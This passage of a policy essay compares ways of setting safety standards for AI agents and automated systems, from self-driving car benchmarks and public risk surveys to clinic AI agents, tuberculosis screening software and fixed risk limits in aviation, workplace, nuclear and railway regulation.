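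The argument from delay applies here too. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing slightly safer cars early would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for much safer ones. Families for Safe Streets answers this with supervised pilots, which let cars start saving lives before they are ten times as safe as human drivers. The strength of that answer depends on the size of the pilots. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, and a company's cars, at four times as safe, would injure 25. Full deployment would prevent 75 injuries a year, while a pilot covering a tenth of journeys would prevent 7.5. Keeping the company in the pilot would therefore mean 67.5 more injuries a year than full deployment. Once its cars became ten times as safe, full deployment would result in 10 injuries a year, only 15 fewer than with the earlier cars.

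A high standard could also protect the market leader from competition. Newcomers need miles on real roads to improve their software, and they cannot get many if only the leader may operate at full scale. The pilots are meant to let newcomers enter the market, and they should help. But a small supervised service will probably earn less than a full one, so newcomers would need investors willing to cover losses for longer.

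### Too few crashes to count

Miller's main reservation is that Guard is harder to check than to state. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, or about 0.1 deaths per 10 million miles. If a fleet drove 10 million miles in some domain and caused one death, it would look ten times as dangerous as human drivers, although a fleet exactly as safe as humans would cause at least one death in about 10% of such tests. If the fleet caused no deaths, the record would prove little, as with Britain's small trials. Miller points out that the problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars cause fewer deaths.

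The rule's arithmetic adds to this difficulty. A fleet that passes Gain has at most a tenth of the crashes that humans would have on the same miles. If it is worse than humans in one domain, that domain must account for less than a tenth of those human crashes, as the icy hill road did. Guard therefore matters only in domains with few miles or low crash rates, where regulators have the least data. They could define larger domains to get more data, but a safe average might then hide a dangerous road.

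Miller proposes two fixes. American states could agree in advance on one list of domains and a minimum amount of driving in each before its record counts. Regulators could also judge each domain by events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations that harm nobody. The framework already has a separate scheme for such violations. A company whose cars keep passing stopped school buses or blocking crosswalks could face a review, then suspension and finally the loss of its permit.

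The first repair is sensible, though it leaves open what happens in a domain that never reaches the minimum. The second would give regulators much more data, and Guard already covers injuries and crashes as well as deaths. But common events are useful only if their rates rise and fall with the rate of deaths, which people care about most. A car could have few minor collisions and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. For breaches of traffic law, regulators may not have a human figure to compare with, because nobody records most of the times human drivers block a crosswalk. In that case they would have to set a limit without reference to humans.

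One part of the framework would require a company seeking a certificate to show that its cars detect pedestrians equally well regardless of skin colour, age, body type or mobility device. Engineers can test this on a track or with recorded images before anyone gets hurt, so it may protect some bystanders better than a requirement based on crash statistics for each domain.

### How much safety people ask for

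Researchers have tried to measure how much safer than human drivers the public wants self-driving cars to be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed a convenience sample of 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. About half answered questions about human-driven cars and the rest about self-driving ones. They rated various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The risk of death that a given share of respondents would accept was four to five times lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven ones.

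The researchers turned this into a proposal for regulators, which the Society for Risk Analysis summarised in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). Under the proposal, cars less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one would be broadly acceptable.

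Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in the Chinese data. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. The ratio for deaths is fairly stable across the two countries, but these results don't give regulators a single multiple for all harms.

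A bigger problem with using these answers as a standard is that a government that took them literally would have to ban human drivers as well. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human-driven cars only if the risk of death were about 90 times lower than it actually was in China. In South Korea, the figure was about eight times. People travel by car every day despite a risk they call unacceptable, presumably because they need to get to work. A survey that asks about risk without asking what people would give up to reduce it will tend to produce very strict answers.

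Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why people are so demanding. In their first study, 1,745 Americans said how safe a self-driving taxi or a human taxi driver would have to be for them to accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The median respondent also estimated that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second study of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

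In both studies, people who rated their own driving highly also demanded more from self-driving cars. This is logical if they believe their ratings, since a very safe driver would take on extra risk by switching to a car only slightly better than average. But most people cannot be much safer than the typical driver, so many of them would refuse a car that was safer than they are.

Overconfidence may not be the cause, however. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants then placed themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Some of the demand seems to come from what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm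 even when it does at least as well as a person.

### The British workshops

Surveys record quick answers to unfamiliar questions. The British government also wanted to know what people would think after learning more. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Each place had one group of drivers and one of non-drivers. The participants were not a representative sample of the country.

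Most workshop participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark for self-driving cars. They were happier with the "careful and competent" driver, but only once they understood that this meant someone better than average. The share who thought this second benchmark was reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, and the share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%. The researchers acknowledge that the organisers may have encouraged support by presenting the benchmark on a graph as a "golden standard".

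A few participants thought automated cars should beat the top 5% of drivers, and one rural non-driver objected to basing the standard on humans at all. An urban non-driver disagreed and said that people do not ban all human drivers after one accident and should give automated cars the same chance. Participants were also stricter about particular incidents than about the general rule. When the organisers described one, participants rarely accepted any excuse and said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. So a government could win support for its benchmark and still face anger after the first serious crash.

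### Demand as a reason and as a forecast

In a democracy, public demand could justify a stricter standard if people understood what they would give up and still wanted it. Existing studies do not show this. Shariff and colleagues asked people whether they would ride in a self-driving car, but a person who wants a safer one can decline to ride. A legal ban would also take that choice away from someone whose alternative is a lift home from a tired friend. Bystanders have a stronger claim because they cannot avoid the risk. Liu and colleagues came closer to the bystanders' situation by asking about deaths across the population, but their respondents rejected the risk from human drivers too.

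The evidence is more useful for predicting public resistance. Shariff and colleagues worry that early accidents could make people reluctant to use self-driving cars for years, leaving more dangerous human drivers on the road. A government that expected one widely reported death to end a useful programme might reasonably wait for safer cars. This would be a practical reason for a stricter standard, and it would weaken as people got used to the cars. Shariff and colleagues note that nervous passengers often become comfortable soon after getting in, and opinions in the British workshops changed within weeks.

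A stricter standard may not be the best response to the resistance. In an experiment with 292 Chinese students, Liu and colleagues described either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk from the car less acceptable because they trusted it less, rather than because they feared it more. When the British researchers asked what evidence of safety people would trust most, about two-fifths of participants chose independent certification or audits, and fewer than a fifth chose figures on collisions and injuries. A regulator could therefore reassure many of these people by having the cars independently checked, without requiring them to be any safer.

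## The case for a lower bar where no human is available

Sometimes no person is available to do a job that an AI agent could do, though the arguments so far assume that one is. A parent whose child has a fever at three in the morning may find that the clinic's phone line opens at eight. A patient who has run out of tablets may wait days for a doctor to renew the prescription, a task that Utah already lets an AI system do for some patients. Because an agent can work at any hour, it often replaces a wait or no service at all. Supporters of a lower bar argue that the agent should then be compared with what these people would otherwise have had. An agent that makes more mistakes than a nurse may still leave them better off.

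### Working out the threshold

Imagine a clinic that wants an agent to answer the calls its nurses cannot take. A correct answer gives the caller a benefit, B, and a wrong one causes a loss, L, both compared with getting no answer. If the agent's error rate is e, the average caller gains:

(1 − e) × B − e × L = B − e × (B + L)

This is positive as long as e is below B/(B + L). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, then L is 4B and the limit is 20%. No clinic would keep a nurse who got a fifth of calls wrong, but callers with no alternative would still gain on average from an agent with an error rate slightly below that.

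Some callers would have spoken to a nurse, but use the agent because it answers at once. Call their share s, and the nurses' error rate h. Without the agent, each of these callers would have gained B − h × (B + L) on average, and everyone else would have gained nothing. The agent therefore improves matters on average if:

B − e × (B + L) > s × [B − h × (B + L)]

Dividing by (B + L) and rearranging gives the limit on the agent's error rate:

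e < (1 − s) × B/(B + L) + s × h

If nurses get 2% of calls wrong, the limit is 20% when no caller would have reached a nurse, 11% when half would have, 3.8% when nine in ten would have, and 2%, the human-equivalent standard, when all would have. So supporters of the two standards can accept the same formula and still disagree about how many people would otherwise get help.

An agent can produce a net gain and still leave many callers worse off. Suppose it gets 8% of calls wrong, and 500 of its 1,000 callers would otherwise have reached a nurse. The 500 with no alternative gain 0.6 each, or 300 in total. Those who would have reached a nurse get 0.6 instead of 0.9, so together they lose 150. The clinic can truthfully report a net gain of 150, although half its callers are worse off and 40 of them get a wrong answer instead of 10. It could avoid most of this loss by sending calls to a nurse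 whenever one is free.

Often, a human is unavailable only until morning. If talking to a nurse at eight would be worth 0.8 to the caller, the agent has to beat 0.8 rather than zero, so its error rate must be below 4%. Similarly, Allianz's policyholders waited for days after the storm, but a person would eventually have decided their claims. A short wait therefore justifies only a slightly looser threshold than the one for humans.

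The limit also depends heavily on L, which is hard to measure. If a wrong answer does 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the limit is 2% even for callers with no other help. The argument for a lower bar is therefore weak when a wrong answer could easily kill someone.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

People also go without a technology's benefits while a regulator withholds approval. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, estimates how many road deaths such a delay might cause. It compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across the 500 scenarios tested, the early policy never led to more deaths in the long term than waiting, and in some it saved over half a million more lives.

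In one scenario from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of the miles Americans travel after 40 years. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt these faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

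These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the model's user supplies how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, along with other inputs such as the growth in traffic and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. They found that waiting could be about as good as early release if cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible.

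It now looks less implausible that driverless cars could improve without mass adoption. Waymo needed real roads to build its safety record, but it drove only about 220 million driverless miles, less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This suggests that limited pilots, such as those in the staged scheme from Families for Safe Streets, can provide much of the learning that RAND expected from general release. However, Waymo's taxis run in selected cities, so the record doesn't show that a car for sale everywhere could improve as fast.

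Like Shariff and colleagues, Kalra worried about the public's reaction to early crashes, warning that a backlash could halt the industry and potentially lead to the most deaths of all. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves imagines the technology going "on ice for 20 years". RAND's two scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose that after a backlash the cars would save only 300,000 lives by 2070, a number invented for this example. Early release would save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 65%, which is (1.1 million − 580,000) ÷ (1.1 million − 300,000).

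This assumes that waiting would prevent any backlash, which is doubtful. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one and 61% said they would be afraid to, despite Waymo's record. Kalra and Groves did not dismiss the danger. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their report as concluding that "a middle ground" between the policies might save the most lives. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

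Even the most permissive policy in the RAND study requires cars to be safer than the average human driver. The study therefore gives a reason not to set the bar far above human level, but doesn't support setting it lower. Kalra came closer to supporting a lower bar when she pointed out that society licenses new human drivers at a fairly low standard because they need time on the road to become good. But a company, unlike a teenager, can also use simulations and cars with safety drivers.

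### The home HIV test

American regulators have approved a home HIV test that misses more infections than a similar test does in clinics. Users of the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test swab their gums, put the swab in a vial and read the result within 40 minutes. A version that trained technicians had used since 2004 detected about 99% of infections from oral fluid. When people test themselves, FDA (2012) expected the home test to detect 92%, so about one in 12 infected users would get a false negative. About one in 5,000 uninfected users would get a false positive.

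The regulator was thinking partly of people who would otherwise not be tested. About 1.2 million Americans had HIV, and one in five of them did not know it. Many of the 50,000 new infections each year came from this undiagnosed group. The agency thought the kit could reveal large numbers of undiagnosed infections, "especially if used by those unlikely to use standard screening methods".

The formula for the clinic's agent shows roughly how much leeway the regulator had. Suppose infected users get a wrong result 8% of the time at home and 1% of the time in a clinic. If a false all-clear is no worse than not testing, the home kit does good on average as long as fewer than about 93% of these users would otherwise have gone to a clinic. A false all-clear may well be worse, because a reassured person may take more risks. If it does as much harm as a correct result does good, the threshold falls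 to about 86%. The kit therefore does good on average by a wide margin unless it mostly attracts people who would otherwise have gone to a clinic.

This was a lower bar for accuracy, but not for evidence. According to American Medical News' *FDA approves in-home HIV test that gives results within an hour* (2012), approval took seven years, and the manufacturer had to show that users could follow the written instructions, interpret the result and get follow-up care. Gaffney's *US Regulators Approve First Over-the-counter HIV Test Kit* (2012) reports that an advisory committee then backed the kit by 17 votes to none. To limit the harm from errors, users who test positive need a second test in a medical setting, and the manufacturer had to run a 24-hour helpline. People who wanted the more accurate test could still go to a clinic.

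### Software that reads chest X-rays

Tuberculosis screening is a closer precedent for AI agents, because software replaces a human's judgement. In 2019, health services diagnosed and treated 7.1 million of the estimated 10 million people with the disease, according to Morton's *WHO recommends CAD with chest x-rays to fight tuberculosis*. Chest X-rays can find many of the others, but many places have nobody trained to read them. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) conditionally recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to screen people aged 15 and over, though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

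On accuracy, this was close to a human-equivalent standard, though it might look like a lower bar for poor countries. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the user chooses the score above which a patient needs further tests. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, an expert group examined three products, each set to catch 90% of confirmed cases. The group then compared the share of healthy people each product correctly cleared with human readers' results in the same studies. The ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between software and people.

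WHO's target for tuberculosis screening is to catch at least 90% of cases and preferably to clear at least 70% of healthy people. If 200 people in a group of 10,000 have the disease, a product that just meets both figures finds 180 of them and misses 20. It also flags 2,940 healthy people, which is acceptable because a flagged X-ray leads only to further tests, not straight to months of drugs. The HIV kit has a similar safeguard. An agent that gives advice or acts directly may have no second test behind it, so neither precedent justifies allowing it the same error rate.

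The shortage of radiologists still influenced the decision, and WHO counted wider access to screening as a benefit. It also noted that in many places doctors without special training read the X-rays, so the software probably compares better with the people available than with the readers in the studies. Even specialists differ a good deal. In an evaluation described in EMJ's *CAD Chest X-Ray for Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, one radiologist flagged 50 of 498 X-rays and another flagged 99 of the same set, while the software flagged 81. But at the cut-off chosen in advance, the software caught only 76.5% of laboratory-confirmed cases, well short of 90%. A clinic can lower the cut-off to catch more cases, but this also causes more false alarms, so a good product can still perform badly at the wrong setting.

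WHO has kept the comparison with humans since then. Its recommendation covers a new product only if independent tests show that it is not inferior to the original three. WHO (2024) also drafted requirements for manufacturers who want its approval, which apply only to software that can replace a human reader. The draft recommends more than 15,350 participants for a screening study in a population where 2% have the disease. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

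The standard was lower in that the software had to match people only at detecting tuberculosis. The products WHO reviewed looked for nothing else, whereas a radiologist might also notice a tumour. WHO acknowledged and accepted this drawback. The rest of the radiologist's job went undone wherever no radiologist also read the X-ray.

### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

Two recent studies from Kenya tested a language model in ordinary clinics. Penda Health runs a chain of them in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its clinical decision support tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read it before continuing. The officer still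 makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

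Three of the Penda researchers, including Korom and Kiptinness, then joined a larger outside group to run a randomised trial at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients recovered any better. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people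 to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that the tool did improve the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans, and it cost about four cents per patient. The reviewers linked no serious harm to it, but they rated 42 pieces of advice from 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A patient alone with a chatbot at night might follow such advice, with no officer there to reject it.

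These results provide little evidence for or against a lower bar where no clinician is available, because every patient saw one. The researchers compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone. Testing the case for a lower bar would require comparing an agent with a waiting list or no service, and counting the people who stopped seeing clinicians once they had the agent.

Agweyu and colleagues also give a reason to question how often the alternative to an agent is no clinician at all. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that health care could have treated occur among people who had reached the health system but received poor care. For these patients the alternative is a clinician, even if not a very good one, and an agent with a 15% error rate could easily be worse.

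### Second-class service

Under a lower bar, a village without a doctor may get an agent that a rich city would reject. Supporters usually reply that banning the agent doesn't send the village a doctor. They are right, but an error can do more harm in the village than in the city. A city patient who gets bad advice can go to a hospital the next day, where someone may notice the mistake. In the village, the lack of clinicians that justifies the agent also means that nobody is there to correct it. Suppose a right answer does 1 unit of good, while a wrong one does 4 units of harm in the city and 9 in the village. For people with no other help, the agent then does more good than harm only if its error rate is below 20% in the city and below 10% in the village.

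Companies might also test unfinished products on people who are in no position to complain, then sell the finished version elsewhere. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who was not involved in the Penda trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active". But a country with few doctors may well have few inspectors too. WHO asks for the same accuracy from tuberculosis software everywhere, which seems fairer than a separate standard for the poor. Countries with the fewest radiologists have the most to gain from software that meets that standard.

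### Temporary gaps that become permanent

An employer can lower the bar for its agent by employing fewer people. Suppose a clinic's evening line has so few nurses that only 10% of callers would reach one. The limit on the agent's error rate is then 18.2%, and an agent with a 15% error rate passes. The clinic had planned to hire more nurses so that half the callers would reach one, but it cancels the plan because the agent is cheaper. The extra nurses would have reduced the limit to 11%, and the agent would have failed. If the clinic also dismisses its current nurses, the limit rises to 20%.

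To prevent this, a regulator could base s on the staff the clinic had before the agent arrived, plus any it could reasonably have hired. It could also approve the agent for two years at a time and tighten the threshold if more human help became available. But if the nurses would have left anyway, using the old staffing level would overstate what callers have lost. And when an approval runs out, the regulator may have to choose between renewing a poor service and taking it away from people who now depend on it.

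### More answers and more errors

An agent that is always available will also make more decisions. If a nurse line handles 1,000 calls a month and answers 2% of them wrongly, 20 callers get a wrong answer. An agent with the same error rate that handles 10,000 calls a month gives 200 wrong answers, so it may harm ten times as many people.

That alone is not a good reason to forbid the agent, since the clinic could cut its errors to zero by closing the line. But the benefits have probably grown less than tenfold, because many people who would never wait in a queue to ask a nurse about a mild headache will ask an agent that replies in seconds. If a correct answer to such a question does only 0.1 units of good, and a wrong one still does 4 units of harm because it might send someone to the wrong medicine, the limit on the error rate falls to 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%. An agent that gets 8% of calls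 wrong could then help people with urgent problems and, on average, harm those with mild headaches. The clinic would do better to set a limit for each type of question and have the agent tell some callers to ring back in the morning.

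## The case for a fixed limit on risk instead of a human comparison

People who favour an absolute risk limit for AI agents argue that human performance is a poor standard because it is often bad, varies from place to place, and does not exist for some tasks.

The safety of human drivers varies greatly between countries and over time, so a standard based on it does too. According to the International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), some of the countries with the lowest road death rates today had rates in the 1960s and 1970s similar to some of the worst now. Suppose human drivers kill 4 people per billion kilometres in one country and 40 in another. An automated car that kills 20 would fail the human comparison in the first country and pass it in the second, although it is equally dangerous to pedestrians in both.

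The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends applying Vision Zero to automated driving. Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, is the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. It does not depend on how well people drive, but it applies to the whole road system, including speed limits and junction design. A regulator could hardly use it as an acceptance threshold for one model of car, since no manufacturer can prove that its car will never kill anyone.

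Some work has no human record to match. Knight Capital's faulty router sent almost 90,000 orders a minute. If human traders mistype one order in 10,000, a router with the same error rate would send about nine bad orders every minute, which would not be acceptable just because people make errors at the same rate. A cap on the firm's losses per hour makes more sense, and a regulator can set one without data on human traders.

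### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have used fixed limits for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners, sets a different limit for each level of harm. The limits apply to "failure conditions", meaning the effects on the aircraft and the people in it when one or more things go wrong.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
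|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation itself requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one to occur during the working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a particular catastrophic condition has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

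The number came from a rough calculation that British officials made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking the combined probability of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

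So the best-known absolute limit in safety regulation came from the accident record of aircraft already flying. It became independent of that record only because regulators kept the number while flying became safer. The FAA has left it unchanged because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service.

Meeting the number is not enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so designers add backups. A manufacturer also cannot rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure does happen.

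### Tolerable risks at work and near reactors

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two limits on risk with a wide band between them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups.

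Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. In British law, this means an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death per year, and a new guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, a benefit of £400,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million. A guard costing £500,000 would probably be compulsory, even though its cost exceeds the benefit, while one costing £10 million would not.

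This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE also describes its numbers as guidelines that officials should interpret with common sense.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its limits to the other dangers people face. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million per year. The NRC also wanted nuclear power to be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity, so even these goals included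 a comparison.

The NRC has also long required operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal maximum. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop this duty but keep the maximum doses. The NRC would instead require stricter protection as doses approach the limit. Its chairman said this would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. But operators would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses that are well below the limit, so they could let those doses rise somewhat without breaking the rules.

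A country that sets a fixed limit on risk can still disagree about how much safety is worth. Britain, for example, is reconsidering how cautious its nuclear regulators should be. In March 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets HSE's framework. A note from the law firm Reed Smith, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gives June 2026 as the panel's deadline and adds that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late.

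### Railways use both approaches

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes two ways to decide whether a new system is safe enough. The first, a French principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), requires a new transport system to be at least as good overall as an equivalent existing one. Because the comparison is overall, an operator can trade one danger against another. Suppose an old line has 2 deaths a year at level crossings and 1 at its doors. A driverless line with 0.5 deaths a year at crossings and 2 at its doors would pass, because the total falls from 3 to 2.5. The Guard rule for self-driving cars would forbid a similar trade between operating domains.

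The second is a German principle called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts with the natural death rate of children between about 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group. The standard puts this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and lets a new transport system add no more than 5% to it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The limit is set at 5% because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. Children's death rates in rich countries have since fallen well below the standard's figure, so updating the calculation would produce a stricter limit.

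Each principle covers cases that the other handles badly. GAMAB can't be applied to a system with no predecessor. The mortality limit can, but it could allow a new line that is much more dangerous than the one it replaces if the old line was very safe. European Union rules also let a railway company follow recognised codes of practice or estimate the risk directly. For a technical failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the rules use the same limit as aviation, one in a billion per operating hour.

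### Many deaths at once

The limits so far mostly concern the risk to one person or the rate of one failure, but regulators also worry about accidents that kill many people at once. To set limits for these, they plot how often accidents might kill N or more people against N, producing an FN-curve. HSE fixes one point on such a chart by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is expected to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

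A regulator has to choose a slope to extend that point to accidents of other sizes. The charts' axes rise in multiples of ten, so a slope of −1 means that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, which Dutch planners long used around chemical plants, it must be a hundred times rarer. The table extends HSE's point with both slopes.

| Deaths in the accident | Most often allowed, slope −1 | Most often allowed, slope −2 |
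|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 years | Once in 2 years |
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years |
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 20,000 years |

For simplicity, this comparison treats each row as accidents of exactly that size. Under the gentler slope, single-victim accidents may kill 100 people in 10,000 years, and so may one accident with 100 victims. Under the steeper slope, single-victim accidents may kill 100 people in 200 years, but an accident that kills 100 people may happen only once in 20,000 years. The steeper slope therefore allows deaths in single-victim accidents at 100 times the rate of deaths in 100-victim accidents.

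Anyone who thinks equal harm deserves equal treatment will find this hard to defend. Supporters of the steeper slope can reply that a disaster may also destroy a community or overwhelm its hospitals. HSE based its own point on what people had been prepared to accept, using a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other kinds of danger, such as burst dams.

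AI agents would raise a new problem for these curves. If a faulty software update makes robotaxis kill 50 people in 50 cities on one evening, a regulator could count that as one accident with 50 deaths or as 50 accidents with one death each. Under the steeper slope in the table, the tolerable limit would be one 50-death accident every 5,000 years, but 50 single-death accidents every century.

### Flying with fewer pilots

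The one-in-a-billion limit applies to equipment. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on pilots' errors. A manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew.

This became important when aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, in which Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit throughout. They drew on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments.

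A lone pilot who falls ill has no colleague to notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation in a colleague, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of it. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Waking the second pilot would not help at once, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

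The lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between visits on average and the planned solo periods lasted two and a half hours.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. But the manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to install, and Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". As in a non-inferiority test, this does not show that the idea is more dangerous. EASA took a similar view of current cockpits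 and decided to concentrate first on introducing new safety technology in flights with two pilots.

A fixed limit on risk might have allowed a monitoring system that could fail the equivalence test for being slower than a human colleague. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. They do not give a unit of time, but suppose it is per flight hour. If a monitoring system missed fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases, the probability of an undetected collapse would be below one in a billion per flight hour. The system could then take four minutes to raise the alarm and still pass, as long as the autopilot kept the aircraft safe in the meantime.

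That calculation would not cover the wrong choice of airport, because nobody knows how often lone pilots make such mistakes or how often those mistakes lead to a crash. Aviation regulators use a fixed limit where engineers can estimate a failure rate, and compare with an existing crew where they cannot. Most AI agents are more like the pilot than the equipment, since their main danger is a bad decision rather than a broken part.

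### The EU AI Act's accuracy duty

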